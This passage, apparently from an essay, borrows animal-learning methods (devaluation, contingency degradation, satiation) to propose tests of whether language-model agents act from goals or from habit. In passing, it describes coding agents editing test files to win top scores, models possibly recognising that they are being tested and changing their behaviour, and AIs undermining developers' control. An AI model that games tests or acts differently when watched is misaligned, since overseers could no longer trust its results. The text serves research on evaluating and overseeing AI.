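This gives a standard error of about 3.3 points with the cue and 3.5 without it. The 5-point drop could be due to chance, though the true drop could be as large as about 11 points. The 70-point drop is 20 times its standard error. The two drops differ by 65 points, with a standard error of about 4.8, so the agent's behaviour clearly depends much less on the value of the code when the cue is present.

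An experimenter who used only the "tests" folder would conclude that the agent runs tests out of habit, and one who used only the "checks" folder would conclude that it has a goal. The next table compares the result with those that the four possibilities might produce, again with invented percentages.

| Pattern | Cue, valued | Cue, worthless | No cue, valued | No cue, worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
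| Standing goal | 90 | 20 | 90 | 20 |
| Habit | 90 | 85 | 20 | 20 |
| Cue-triggered goal | 90 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Cue-strengthened action | 80 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| The coding agent | 90 | 85 | 90 | 20 |

The coding agent doesn't match any single row because it behaves like an agent with a habit when the cue is present and like one with a standing goal otherwise. Similarly, Bouton's well-practised rats pressed out of habit in the training box but adjusted to devaluation elsewhere.

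The cue might also just strengthen the action. When the code is worthless, the cue raises the rate of running the tests from 20 to 85 per cent, which multiplies the odds by about 23. The same boost when the code is needed would raise the rate from 90 to over 99 per cent, but it stayed at 90. That counts against this explanation unless something else held the rate down. For instance, if formatting errors made a tenth of the agent's responses unusable, the rate could not exceed 90 per cent and the cue's effect would be hidden. It is better to choose a task on which the agent acts only about half the time when the cue is absent and the outcome is valuable.

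The experimenter could also disable the usual command for running the tests, to see whether the cue triggers a fixed response or keeps the agent pursuing an outdated goal. An agent still trying to produce working code should look for another way to run the tests, while an agent acting from habit would be more likely to repeat the disabled command.

The standard errors above reflect only chance variation in the responses of one trained copy. The maze experiments showed that repeating the same training from a different random start can produce different preferences. If the drop varied between copies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average for five copies would have a standard error of at least about 4.5 points, however many trials each copy did.

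### When persistence is not a habit

An agent may keep acting because it still wants the outcome. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues checked for this by asking people, just before the test, how pleasant they found the picture that now cost them money and the one that still earned it. People whose ratings of the two pictures differed more also tended to adjust their key presses more, with a rank correlation of 0.32 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). The researchers also reanalysed earlier snack experiments by Pool and Gera, and found correlations of 0.20 and 0.28 between how much people adjusted their responses and how far the snack's rated pleasantness had fallen. The correlations are modest and the researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, so weak devaluation probably explains only some of the persistence. But the results do show that some people can still want the reward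 even when the average rating falls.

Researchers should check that the devaluation worked for each person or, with a model, for each wording of the message. A model told that its code will never run may still think that the user wants to study the code or that someone will grade it. Researchers could make the outcome harmful instead of merely worthless, as Vázquez-Millán and colleagues did. For example, the user might say that a working version would overwrite the one customers depend on.

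Persistence scores can also mislead. Some people in the same experiment never pressed for the devalued outcome during the test, yet they ended up in the insensitive group because they had pressed so rarely during training that their rate could hardly fall. Publishing the rates in all four conditions, as well as the differences between them, reveals such cases.

Even a complete devaluation may not change behavior in the test if the subject treats the two as different situations. *Model-based control can give rise to devaluation-insensitive choice* demonstrates this with a simulated animal that has no habits and chooses every action by planning. The animal sorts its experiences into situations and learns separately what leads to what in each. It first learned to press a lever for food, and then the food made it ill. If the illness happened in a different place, the animal assigned it to a separate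 situation and kept pressing in the original place, where it still expected the food to be good.

Longer training had the same effect even when everything happened in one place. After 30 training trials, the animal mostly treated the illness as new information about the familiar situation, and it pressed less. After 60 trials, good food had become so predictable that the illness was more surprising, and the animal was more likely to conclude that it was in a new situation. It therefore pressed more than it did after 30 trials, which looks just like a habit forming with practice.

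The usual check on devaluation did not reveal the mistake, because the simulated animal refused the food when it was offered freely. With no lever present, the offer resembled the situation where the food had made the animal ill. The simulation shows only that a planner could behave this way, not that overtrained rats are planning. But it means a model may correctly say in a chat that an outcome is worthless and still pursue it as a coding agent. To reduce this risk, the experimenter should announce the change in the same setting as the test and check there that the agent knows about it.

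An agent also can't adjust if it doesn't know which action earns which outcome. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues tested 123 people and excluded 16 who could not match the pictures with the rewards, because they might otherwise have seemed to be acting out of habit. Excluding such cases makes sense in a study of habits, but Schulz and Scheuber's design predicts poor knowledge of outcomes as one possible result, so experimenters using it should record these cases instead.

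Asking a subject about outcomes can remind it of what it is supposed to do. Experimenters can avoid this with a model by questioning one copy and testing another. However, Højmark and colleagues found that models often knew a fact when asked but failed to recall it during a task. A better check is to give the first copy a small task that requires the knowledge, such as choosing the action that would produce a particular outcome.

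Finally, the model may suspect that it is being tested. The psychologist Martin Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for cues that let participants work out what the experimenter expects of them. A model told that an outcome is worthless, and then given a chance to pursue it, may recognise the classic experiment and stop because that is the expected response, which would make a habit look like goal-directed behaviour. If the model instead treats the announcement as a trick, it may keep pursuing the outcome, and the tester could mistake a goal for a habit.

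The experimenters could make the change less conspicuous, for example by mentioning the cancelled project in an ordinary list of company news. They could also train the model to believe that the outcome is worthless, with the method Højmark and colleagues used to measure the grader gap.

### Breaking the link, or satisfying the want

Other experiments can help because different mistakes affect them. Contingency degradation leaves the outcome valuable but makes the action unnecessary. The benefit of acting depends on two things:

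benefit of acting = (chance of the outcome with the action − chance without it) × worth of the outcome

Devaluation reduces the value of an outcome to zero, while contingency degradation makes the outcome equally likely whether or not the agent acts. Suppose the coding agent has a 90 per cent chance of finding an error if it runs the tests and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. If finding the error is worth 1, the benefit of running the tests is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the company's server then starts running every test automatically and reporting the results to the agent, the chance is 90 per cent either way. The agent no longer gains anything by running the tests itself, even though working code is still as valuable as before.

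If the agent still runs the tests, weak devaluation can't be the reason. It is also less convincing that the agent thinks it is in a new situation. *Model-based control can give rise to devaluation-insensitive choice* points out that an animal that concluded it was in a new situation would not expect pressing to produce food there, so it should press less. But a cautious agent might run the tests again in case the server had missed something. The experimenter could give the agent evidence that the server is reliable and add a short delay or a small charge to each extra run.

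Satiation means giving the agent what it wants in advance, as experimenters do when they let a rat eat its fill. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes this as a safety measure. If an AI has an unintended preference that is easy to satisfy, such as wanting a high score, developers could satisfy it for as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control. The AI would then have less reason to cheat for the score and could concentrate on its work. The essay compares this to hunger, which rarely makes people steal if they can easily get food.

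To find out how much reward is enough, developers offer the AI a choice on a real task between a guaranteed reward and a gamble. The gamble gives it a 99 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, and otherwise a neutral outcome. They adjust the guaranteed reward until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two. If its favourite outcome is worth 100 to it and the neutral one 0, the guaranteed reward is worth 99. They repeat this across tasks, and Redwood Research expects that the AI may want different things when chatting and when coding. Such a difference would suggest that its preferences depend on context, provided that the AI took the offers equally seriously in both settings.

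The same procedure could test for habit. Suppose editing the test files raises a coding agent's chance of a top score from 50 to 90 per cent. If the developers guarantee a top score either way, the agent no longer gains anything by editing them. An agent that edited the files to get a high score should now stop, while one that did so out of habit should continue. Redwood Research expects some of this cheating to be "hardwired" and to continue despite satiation. Some might also continue because training has given the agent false beliefs about what its developers want.

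An agent that already has its reward may put less effort into everything, so an experimenter using satiation needs to check whether the agent also does less honest work. Manusky and colleagues handled the equivalent problem in mice by comparing the effects of filling up on two flavours. The promise of a reward must also be credible, and a model may doubt that the developers will keep it. The essay reports a trial of the method on Claude Opus 4.6, which was offered donations to charity and other cheap rewards and mostly denied having preferences of its own. The trial consisted of only two conversations, both of which included a draft of the essay, so it is weak evidence of what Claude wants. But it shows how hard it may be to find out what would satisfy a model.

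### Can goal-directedness be measured at all?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, any food, or cheese now but not later. Each description can be divided further, and the same behaviour may fit many of them. If the maze has no cheese, wandering is as good a strategy as any, so the mouse's behaviour can't show whether it wants cheese. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well the researcher's chosen description fits the system.

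Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to train a classifier to recognise from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They attribute this to many different sets of weights being able to serve the same goal. This is a problem for the silencing step, since the pathway behind a habit in one agent may look different in another. But the tasks involved only sorting points into two groups, and the classifier was given the networks' weights, not their activity. The result doesn't rule out finding goals in an agent's activity as it works.

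The objection is most damaging to attempts to identify a system's one true goal. A devaluation test only checks whether an agent still does a certain thing after a certain outcome loses its value, so two experimenters who disagree about what a goal is can still agree on the result. Further tests can narrow down the description of the goal. If a rat stops working for grain pellets after eating its fill of them but still works for sugar, it was not after just any food. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that there will always be finer distinctions left to test, so a report of a devaluation result should name the outcome and the setting. They accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions.

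One such measure, by Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tries to separate an agent's effort from its ability:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance)

In one task from Everitt and colleagues, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement was slightly off. They first tested how accurately the model could measure a single block, then simulated how tall a tower it could build with that accuracy. Suppose random choices give an average tower of 15 centimetres, the model's measuring skill would allow 17, and it actually builds one of 16.5. It has gained 1.5 of a possible 2 centimetres over random choice, so its score is 0.75.

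Most of the eight models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, did not fully use their abilities. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once before moving on. The models ranked similarly across the tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something fairly stable about them.

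But the score can't be used to distinguish a goal from a habit, because the outcome is never devalued. A model could score close to 1 by always measuring each block ten times, simply because training had rewarded this. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with counting how many measurements a model takes, since some models get stuck repeating the same command. A low score is also ambiguous, because it covers only the goal in the prompt and the model may be pursuing a different one, such as keeping its answers short.

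*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* adds two other checks. It changes the layout of a grid without changing the task's difficulty, to see whether the agent performs just as well, and it looks for information about the goal in the agent's internal activity. Both make it easier to tell whether an agent lacks a goal or only the skill to reach it. But an agent with a well-practised habit might also pass the layout test, and finding information about the goal there doesn't show that the agent uses it to choose its actions.

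Everitt and colleagues came close to a devaluation test when they told Gemini 2.0 Flash "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". Its performance fell, but "why bother" also suggests making less effort, so the model may have been following that hint. A cleaner test would tell the model only that the block tower it is building will be taken down before anyone looks at it, and would compare its performance with that of a model told the same about a different tower. If the model still measured the blocks carefully and built the tallest tower it could, its effort would not depend on whether anyone needed the tower, however high its score for goal-directedness.
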